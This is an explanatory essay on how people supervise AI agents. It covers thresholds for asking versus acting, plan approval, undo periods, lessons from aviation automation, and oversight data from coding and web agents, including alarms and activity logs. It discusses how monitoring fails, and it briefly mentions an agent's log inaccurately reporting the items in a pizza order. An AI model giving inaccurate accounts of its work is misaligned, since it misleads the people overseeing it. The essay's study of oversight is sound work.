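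| Ask | 0.8 | −0.2 | p − 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correct booking is worth 1 to her and an unwanted one costs her 4. Asking costs 0.2 either way, for the interruption. Two thresholds follow:

- Asking beats doing nothing when p − 0.2 is above 0, so when p exceeds 0.20.
- Acting beats asking when 5p − 4 is greater than p − 0.2. That means 4p must exceed 3.8, so p must exceed 0.95.

An assistant that is 90% sure should therefore ask, because asking is worth 0.7 and acting only 0.5.

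In general, the assistant should act without asking when the probability that the user wants the action is above L / (L + C), where L is the net loss that asking prevents if she doesn't want the action and C is the loss from asking if she does. Here L is 3.8 and C is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.95. If an undo button cuts the loss from an unwanted booking from 4 to 0.5, L falls to 0.3 and the threshold to 0.60. An assistant that is 90% sure she wants the booking should then make it without asking, even though it is no better at guessing what she wants. If the loss from an unwanted booking were 20, the threshold would be 0.99.

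The values also change with the situation. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. LookOut's users could set the values or the two thresholds themselves to control how often it interrupted them. LookOut could also do less when its inference was uncertain. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

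### What the rule leaves out

The example assumes that the traveller always refuses a booking she doesn't want. Suppose she instead approves half of the unwanted bookings out of habit. The average loss from asking about an unwanted booking is then 2.2, which is the interruption plus half of the loss of 4, so asking is the best option only when p is between about 0.73 and 0.90. If she approves more than three-quarters of unwanted bookings, asking is never the best option, and the assistant should either act or do nothing. The professional testers who approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands would be above that threshold.

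The example also assumes that the traveller places no value on deciding for herself. If being asked is worth 0.1 to her whatever her answer, or a tenth of the value of a correct booking, the threshold for acting rises from 0.95 to 0.975. If it is worth 0.2, the assistant should never book without asking. The average control premium in the quiz experiment of Owens and colleagues was close to 0.1, although most people there had a premium of zero. An assistant designed with one value for everybody will therefore ask some users too often and others too rarely.

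Someone also has to estimate p, and language models are often wrong when they express confidence. If an assistant is 97% sure about a booking but such bookings are right only 80% of the time, it will act without asking. Acting is then worth nothing on average, while asking would have been worth 0.6. Someone also has to set the values, and a company that earns a commission on each booking has a reason to set the penalty for an unwanted one too low.

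A high p also doesn't mean that the user wants the action done unseen, as the students whose agent emailed a professor discovered.

### Checking a long task

Arranging a trip with a hotel, taxis and restaurants can take an agent dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue that Horvitz's approach doesn't extend to such tasks because it covers single decisions. They tried nine agent systems and found that most carried out the whole task before the user could confirm anything. Some paused, but only when they couldn't continue, for example because they had no payment details.

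In a preliminary study, seven of eight people disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step didn't appeal either, and one person would rather have done the work herself. When people checked, they mostly reviewed the result, went through the steps from the beginning to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the steps after it. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time this routine takes.

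Suppose a task has 20 steps of one minute each and the agent makes a mistake in step 4. If the user checks only at the end, the agent wastes 17 minutes of work. If she checks after every five steps, it wastes only two minutes, but she has to check three more times.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised agents both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.5%, and 39 people preferred them. The experiment can't show whether the model's timing is better than checking every few steps, because it didn't test that alternative. The model also times checks to save time, but a traveller who enjoys choosing her hotel might want a check there even if it makes the task slower.

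### Approving the plan or the steps

An agent can also show its plan before it acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared approving the plan with approving each action in an experiment with 248 people. Participants supervised an agent in six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The plan provided was correct for half of the tasks and flawed for the other half.

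Some participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan, while others had to accept it as it was. Separately, some had to approve each action as the agent carried out the plan, and could give it feedback or specify a different action. For the others, the agent ran by itself. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

| Task | No involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
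|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Changing an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing helped with the currency trades. The plan put both trades into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a trade unless someone split the step, which few participants did successfully. In the three tasks with correct plans, people who could edit made the plans worse on average, and in the alarm task this also led to more wrong results.

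Approving the agent's actions helped participants most in the Japan trip task. The agent often picked an itinerary that contradicted the request, and some participants noticed and corrected it. In the other tasks, approving actions did not reliably affect whether the result was correct.

Neither kind of involvement made people better overall at judging when to trust the agent. Among participants who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed plans. He et al. suspect that the clear, well-structured text misled these participants, but the study didn't vary the wording. One participant mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine". Involvement also made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

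The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. With a better planner, people would find fewer flaws to fix and have more chances to make a good plan worse. But participants had only just learned that each step must contain exactly one action, and this rule caused some of the damage. They were also carrying out somebody else's wishes, whereas a traveller who edits her own plan may be adding a preference that no answer key contains. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently do use the planning stage to intervene.

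Even with the highest-quality plans, the agent got 235 of 717 tasks wrong. Once the agent had started, participants couldn't go back to the plan to add a step they discovered was missing. He and colleagues recommend letting people fix the plan and the agent's actions together.

### Editing a proposal

People who can only accept or reject a proposal must start again if they dislike one detail. Editing lets them keep the rest. Even when LookOut guessed wrong about a meeting, it usually left the user near the right place in her calendar, so she could correct the guess without starting again.

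People seem to prefer changing an agent's action to explaining what is wrong with it. In He and colleagues' experiment, participants who could intervene in the agent's actions specified an action themselves 445 times and gave written feedback 254 times. This preference may depend on the agent, since feedback is more attractive if the agent responds to it correctly.

An edit box lets people change only the fields it contains. A traveller who can change the departure time but not the airport can't correct an assistant that chose the wrong airport. As with the adjustable forecasts, being able to make small edits may make users more willing to accept the assistant without giving them much influence.

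Editing also takes knowledge. A traveller can easily replace 07:15 with 10:00, but she can't correct a baggage rule she has never read. For details like that, a link to the airline's page is more useful than an editable field.

### What users want to confirm

In the Apple study *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Cheng, Liang and colleagues examined what people want from an agent that operates a computer for them. Twenty participants from a large technology company typed commands to what they thought was an agent, but a researcher in another room was moving the mouse. Participants used the pretend agent either to rent a holiday home or to shop online. The researcher sometimes made deliberate mistakes, got stuck, or came to a step that involved spending money or contacting someone.

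Participants consistently wanted to give permission before the agent did anything irreversible, such as making a purchase they couldn't cancel. They also wanted to confirm before it contacted other people on their behalf. One participant found it "a bit scary" that the agent was about to start a voice call with customer service. The amount mattered for payments, and one participant thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza but would hesitate over large purchases. Another wanted the agent to log in, enter the payment details and stop just before the final click.

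This fits Horvitz's rule, since irreversible and expensive mistakes raise the threshold for acting. But participants also wanted to step in where little was at stake. Someone browsing a shop might want to choose between two products with similar names, because if the agent silently picks one, she may never learn that the other exists. A participant who had never registered a bus card wanted to go through the registration step by step, although he didn't consider it high-stakes. Being asked would help these users learn what they wanted or how a website worked, as well as prevent mistakes.

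Some participants always wanted to see the agent's plan, to check that it had understood them, while others wanted one only for long, risky or unfamiliar tasks. Participants generally didn't expect to watch the agent closely in real use, because watching it would save them little time, but several pointed out that they would miss its errors if they didn't. One proposed that the agent detect whether the user is paying attention. If she is, it could consult her on small choices. Otherwise, it could make them itself and report them later.

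The participants worked in technology and already knew something about such agents, so other users may want more help or more confirmation. They also stated their preferences after a single session, with none of their own money at risk. The study is good evidence of which steps people want an agent to ask about, but it can't show whether they would read the questions in everyday use.

An agent that asks only about important steps must be able to recognise them. 9to5Mac describes separate Apple research that proposes a benchmark for how well models understand the stakes of their actions, but notes that the research doesn't yet settle when an agent should ask. If an agent treats a non-refundable fare as an ordinary one, it won't ask the traveller about it, even though she wanted to be asked.

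### Limits in advance and undo periods

A user can also decide before the task begins. She might set a maximum price, exclude an airport or forbid the agent from opening certain apps. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants never wanted an agent to open his health app, and another wanted it to ask again before it used anything outside the browser, such as his microphone.

A limit that the software enforces works as well on the two-hundredth action as on the first, because it doesn't depend on the user's attention. A traveller who excludes connections through Madrid has changed the outcome even if she never looks at the booking. But she has to foresee the problem, since a price limit of 200 euros won't stop the assistant from booking a cheap flight to the wrong city. People may also put off the decision by choosing "ask" for most of their rules, as they did in Yan's simulation.

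An undo period lets a person decide after the assistant has acted. An email program can hold a message for a minute, or a shop can allow a day to cancel an order. The undo button in the earlier example cut the threshold for acting from 0.95 to 0.60, but only because the traveller always noticed an unwanted booking in time. If she notices only half of them, the average loss rises from 0.5 to 2.25, and the threshold is 0.91. Most of the benefit therefore depends on a clear notice that reaches her before the period ends.

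Undoing one step in a longer task is harder, because later steps may depend on it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted to return to a particular decision without losing all the work. One suggested a tree showing the paths the agent had taken and the ones it had passed over, so the user could send it back to choose another branch. The tree would also show the user alternatives she might otherwise never see.

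### Switching control during a task

People may want to decide some parts of a task and leave others to the assistant. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied this with a form of chess in which two partners share each move. Before every move, the human player chose between two modes. In "brain" mode, the player named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the AI decided how to move it. In "hand" mode, the AI named the type of piece and the player made the move.

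Eight members of a chess club each played a full game with an AI partner of intermediate strength. In 381 choices, they picked hand mode 192 times and brain mode 189 times, and switched modes 133 times. They tended to switch when a single move could affect the game more. In interviews, they said they often used hand mode when they had too many options or didn't know what to do, and brain mode when they wanted to protect a valuable piece or avoid a blunder.

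Players in brain mode thus controlled what mattered to them, although the AI made the final move. In hand mode they made the final move, but only after the AI had ruled out most of the alternatives, and they had no choice if the piece it named had only one legal move. Likewise, a traveller who chooses the flight and lets the assistant pay may have more influence than one who presses the payment button on a flight the assistant chose.

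Players made slightly worse moves after switching modes, by about a tenth of a pawn according to a strong chess program. Nargund and colleagues suggest that choosing a mode every turn burdened players because they had to think about who should decide as well as about the board. But players also switched in more delicate positions, where good moves may have been harder to find, so switching may not have caused the weaker moves. The analysis treats hundreds of moves by eight people as if they were independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

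To reduce the burden, an assistant could suggest switching modes when the user seems to want to. Nargund and colleagues trained a model to predict switches from signals such as eye movements, facial expressions and the position on the board, and it was right 64.7% of the time. Players kept the same mode in about 65% of their choices, so a program that never predicted a switch might have been right about as often, though useless for suggesting one. For now, users who want to change modes are probably better off with a visible button.

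### Thinking before seeing the answer

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, an approach called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants either answered before they saw the AI's advice, saw the advice only if they asked for it, or had to wait for it. They relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they were shown the advice with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more.

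Later tests suggest that having people answer before they see the AI's advice also makes them more likely to reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful, though they didn't take longer. Answering first apparently made them stick to their own opinion more, without making them better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

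Results with language models are also mixed. In one of the trials in *AI Consilium*, physicians did better with AI whether they answered before or after consulting it. The dermatology physicians, who answered first, still gave up some correct answers. Answering first at least leaves a record of what the person thought, so an employer or researcher can see when the AI changed her mind.

For many tasks, delegating saves no work if people must produce their own answer before seeing the assistant's. A traveller, for example, would still have to find her own flight. A design that takes less effort would have her write down her latest arrival time and maximum price before seeing a proposal. She could then compare the proposal with limits she had set independently.

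Such a step makes each question take more effort to answer but may improve the answers. Suppose it adds 0.1 to the cost of asking and cuts the share of unwanted bookings that the traveller approves by habit from a half to a quarter. With the earlier values, asking would then be best when p is between 0.65 and 0.90, instead of 0.73 and 0.90. If it improved her answers less than that, the extra effort might not be worth it.

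### Formal and real authority in each design

The designs differ in whether the traveller keeps the right to decide (formal authority) and whether her judgement determines the outcome (real authority).

| Design | Formal authority | Real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Kept over the plan, but not over each action | Strong if she adds her own wishes and the agent follows the plan |
| Editing | Kept | Limited to what she can change and knows enough to judge |
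| Limits in advance | Given up for actions within the limits | Strong for whatever the limits cover, even if she never looks |
| Confirming important steps | Kept for the steps the agent recognises as important | Depends on whether she reads the request and can judge it |
| Undo period | Shared until the period ends | Depends on whether she notices in time |
| Switching modes | Changes with the mode | Strong if she keeps the part of the decision that matters to her |
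| Answering first | Kept | Probably stronger, but at a cost in effort or satisfaction |

Confirmation prompts and advance limits give people nearly opposite kinds of control. A traveller who approves every booking without reading it has full formal authority but little real authority. One who sets careful limits and lets the assistant book within them gives up the final choice of flight, but her judgement still determines which flights it can book.

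The designs can also make up for one another's weaknesses. The traveller could set a maximum price and exclude Madrid, choose among three flights, and then confirm a non-refundable payment. Her limits would apply even if she were distracted, and choosing among three flights would let her express preferences she hadn't thought of in advance. The confirmation would give her a chance to notice a wrong date, and she would be more likely to read it if it were the only one that day.

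## Supervising an assistant that acts by itself

A traveller who lets an assistant book within a price limit may still want to stop a bad booking. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A person gives a machine its goals, watches it work and steps in when something goes wrong. The assistant no longer asks her about the 07:15, so she has to notice for herself if it is booking it for the wrong day.

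A supervisor's power to step in changes the outcome only if she notices a problem, understands it, decides what to do, and then acts before the effect is irreversible. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, gives a similar list: supervisors of AI agents need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and intervene in time.

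### Twenty seconds to stop a step

Suppose a user has 20 seconds to stop each step an agent takes, and she glances at the screen once every 60 seconds. If a step begins at a random moment, she has a one in three chance of seeing it in time. She can't do better than that with one glance a minute. Irregular glances catch fewer steps because some fall close together and cover the same steps twice. If she glanced at random moments, still averaging once a minute, she would see about 28% of the steps in time.

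Stopping a step takes longer than seeing it. If she needs eight seconds to understand a step and press the button, she has to look within its first 12 seconds, and the share of steps she can stop drops to one fifth. If she also recognises only half of the bad steps she sees, she stops one in ten of them overall. To have a chance of stopping every bad step, she would have to look every 12 seconds, and she would then gain little by delegating the task.

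People can also notice a problem without understanding it. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes an Airbus that crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994. The copilot had accidentally switched on a mode for abandoning the landing, so the autopilot tried to climb while the pilots tried to land. They couldn't work out why the aircraft was so hard to control. The autopilot's design at the time kept them from overriding it by pushing against the controls, though switching it off would have worked. The aircraft stalled, and 264 people died.

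### Ironies of automation

Automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing on earlier research rather than her own experiment. She noted that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people with the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. People then have to watch for failures and take over when one occurs.

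Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

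Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An operator usually takes over when something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual despite being out of practice. She also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what was happening, but an operator who has to respond to an alarm at once can't do this.

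A further irony is that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't repeat the computer's calculations in real time, so can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

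Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. This looks like the desire for control that economists have measured, but the operators may also have done it to keep up the skills they would need in an emergency.

### Recovering from a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge, and then made the system fail. Poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People who had more control while the system was working lost less of this awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from actively working things out to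 passively receiving information, which would mean that a supervisor can lose track even while watching the screen.

Keeping the final choice may help people stay alert. In a flight simulation in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when they controlled weapon release themselves than when the computer did everything.

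The broadest summary of such experiments is a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss in a critique of this field. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over later stages of the work, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or more of a given stage. For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues calculated how closely the ranking of conditions by automation matched their ranking by performance. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, and −1 means always with a lower one.

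| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine work but worsen recovery from failure. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. The trade-off looked much sharper in experiments that compared systems that only supplied information with systems that chose or carried out actions. The correlations in those experiments were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery, but only two of them measured recovery, so the recovery figure is much less reliable than its size suggests.

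These correlations show how consistent the effects were but not how large. An experiment in which automation slowed recovery by one second could count as much as one in which the delay was a minute. The experiments also had conflicting results. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which tested 30 people, more automation went with better awareness and a higher workload. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, where behaviour emerges from the whole system. Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

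### Consent or exception

Aviation researchers distinguish two ways to share decisions with automation. Under management by consent, the automation can't act until the pilot agrees, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Under management by exception, it can start an action by itself, and the pilot steps in if necessary, as at levels 6 and 7.

In a survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation management strategies* found a strong preference for consent, and the reason pilots gave most often was control. They leaned more towards exception when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or were doing something less critical. Current practice is closer to exception. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, cockpit automation typically acts and then informs the pilot.

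Requiring pilots to approve an automated action doesn't guarantee that they catch a bad one. In a simulator experiment, 30 pilots flew eight descents with automation that needed their agreement before acting. Each flight contained a conflict, such as an air traffic control instruction that the automation carried out incorrectly. Pilots often failed to notice the conflict and so let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

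Olson's explanation is that pilots of highly automated aircraft check for the change they expect rather than scanning all their instruments. Some flight computers, for example, delete the altitude limits for an approach when the pilot selects a different runway. A pilot who checks only that the new runway appears won't notice that the limits are gone. A traveller who asks her assistant for a later flight might likewise check the new time and not notice that the assistant has removed her checked bag from the booking.

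Supervising by exception has a different weakness, which Dekker and Woods (1999) studied in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would handle only exceptions. The participants then worked through simulated incidents, such as a communication failure or a loss of cabin pressure. Controllers found it hard to justify stepping in early, because the pilots might still have solved the problem and intervening would have slowed traffic. If they waited, they had to take over while the situation was getting worse.

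Dekker and Woods attribute part of this difficulty to two meanings of "exception". It can mean a problem in the process or a problem in how others are handling it, and a supervisor usually needs to step in only in the second case. They cite a 1976 report on steel plants where supervisors couldn't tell whether the automatic controls were already correcting a fault. The supervisors didn't know whether stepping in would interfere, so they often let the fault get worse.

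So neither approach is better for every action. Requiring consent helps only if the user has time to consider an action and knows enough to judge it, while supervising by exception helps only if something alerts her when she needs to look.

### What researchers have tested with AI agents

Researchers have begun to test parts of this chain with language-model agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. Watching more closely might not have helped, since they needed to know what to test.

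Another experiment, with 48 participants, compared four ways of overseeing an agent that used live websites. The method affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than whether they could correct one once it was visible. There were fewer problematic actions with methods in which people worked with a plan. This suggests that a traveller would do better to set out her wishes beforehand than to rely on catching mistakes later.

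*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who use agents at work set controls in advance, plan with the agent, monitor it as it runs and review the result. But a person who supervises an agent may know little about how it works. One developer saw only the results from the agents that assigned tasks, and thought another team had probably set them up.

These experiments provide little evidence about Bainbridge's concerns over long periods of monitoring and fading skills. They also don't repeat the main comparison in the 2014 meta-analysis, in which people take over by hand after working with different degrees of automation. Until recently, most agents didn't run long enough for a supervisor's attention to fade as Bainbridge described. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a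 person intervened.

### Experienced users of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the largest set of data on how people supervise an agent in ordinary use. A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew quickly, and by January one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

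Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users still pay attention but supervise differently. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

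The same figures could also mean that people check less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Some may have turned off the prompts because of approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges. But neither a low interruption rate nor a high approval rate proves neglect.

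The two averages don't show whether experienced users supervise an agent that runs without approval prompts, because the people who skip the prompts may not be the people who interrupt. Suppose, using invented figures, that experienced users run 40% of their turns without prompts and interrupt 9% of all turns. They could be interrupting 15% of the turns without prompts and 5% of the others, which would mean they actively supervise the agent. They could also be interrupting only 3% of the turns without prompts and 13% of the others, which would mean they mostly leave the agent alone when it runs without prompts.

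Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others interrupted because they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the software's default at the time made newcomers approve every action.

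The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users still supervise the agent, but only weak evidence that they catch the errors that matter. Researchers could get better evidence by tracking how often the same people interrupt over time, on tasks of similar difficulty and in sessions without approval prompts. They would also need to know which turns contained a serious mistake, and whether the user stopped the agent before or after the mistake took effect.

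An experiment could randomly assign experienced users either to approve actions or to supervise without prompts, and plant harmless faults in their work. Active supervisors should stop a larger share of the serious faults than of the trivial ones, and stop them in time. The comparison with manual approval matters because people who turn off prompts they weren't reading lose little protection, and the professional testers who saw a prompt for a planted dangerous command usually approved it.

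### Alerts

An alert can save a user from having to keep checking the screen. *CURA* (2026) describes an alarm for agents that operate a computer. The alarm uses screenshots and records of the agent's actions, and it requires no changes to the agent. Statistical calibration is meant to keep its errors below a chosen limit.

False alarms can make even an accurate alarm useless. Suppose one step in 500 is harmful, and an alarm goes off for 90% of harmful steps and 5% of harmless ones. In 5,000 steps, it catches nine of the ten harmful ones and raises about 250 false alarms, so only one alarm in 29 is real. A user would soon learn to dismiss the alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about 14 alarms, nine of them real.

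Alerts also have to come at the right time. Dekker and Woods found that fixed thresholds for alerting controllers tend to trigger too early or too late. Timing is also difficult with agents because they often correct their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied these recoveries in *When to Intervene?* and recommend that people step in mainly for errors the agent is unlikely to fix by itself. That would spare users many needless alerts, but some mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, can't be undone even if the agent notices them.

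An alert is no use if the agent's action takes effect immediately. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as writing a draft or doing a dry run. A draft gives the user time to respond, as an undo period does.

### Activity logs

Most agents log their actions, so a user who looks away can read the log later. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in three studies of 12 people each. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and displays its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots.

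In the first study, participants found the log long, repetitive and hard to return to. A log can also be wrong. One participant was ordering a pizza and side dishes, and according to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

The researchers then compared three summaries of completed tasks. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that set out what the task required. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. A flowchart makes the process look orderly but can hide a mistake in one of the steps.

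For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a log around the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to count as a meaningful effect in so small a study. People who missed an error with the new log were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old log. A readable log therefore saves time, but it may also reassure people who have missed an error.

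### Pauses that the agent starts

An agent can also stop and ask the user, who then has a say in that step without having to notice the problem first. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and that on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

Offering a choice between approaches accounted for 35% of the assistant's reasons for stopping, and asking for approval or confirmation accounted for 11%. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user is a consultant in the first case and an approver, who has less influence, in the second.

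These figures show that the agent pauses more on hard tasks, but not whether it pauses when it is about to make a mistake. A user who relies on these pauses will miss any mistake that the agent makes confidently. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The most useful missing figure is the share of serious mistakes that were preceded by a pause.

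### How many agents can one person supervise?

Many participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study said they wanted to do something else while a slow agent worked. The researchers had them run three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit a technical fault, 16 ended with a wrong result. Nobody did the same tasks one at a time, so it is unclear how much of this came from divided attention.

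The limit is probably low, judging by simple arithmetic. If the user who glances at her screen once a minute had three agents to watch, she would look at each only once every three minutes, and her chance of seeing a step within its 20 seconds would fall from one in three to one in nine. She can't necessarily supervise more agents if they work for longer between checks. If each agent works for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of her time, five agents keep her fully occupied. Five also keep her fully occupied if each works for 40 minutes and then needs ten minutes of checking.

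The right number also depends on how much of an agent's work needs review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If each review takes equally long, one person could handle about a third more work from the second system.

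There seems to be no good experimental evidence for a particular limit on how many agents one person can supervise. To find the limit, an employer could plant harmless faults in the work of one, two, four and eight agents, and record how many faults the supervisor stops in time. The limit would be the number of agents beyond which she starts to miss faults she would have caught with a single agent.
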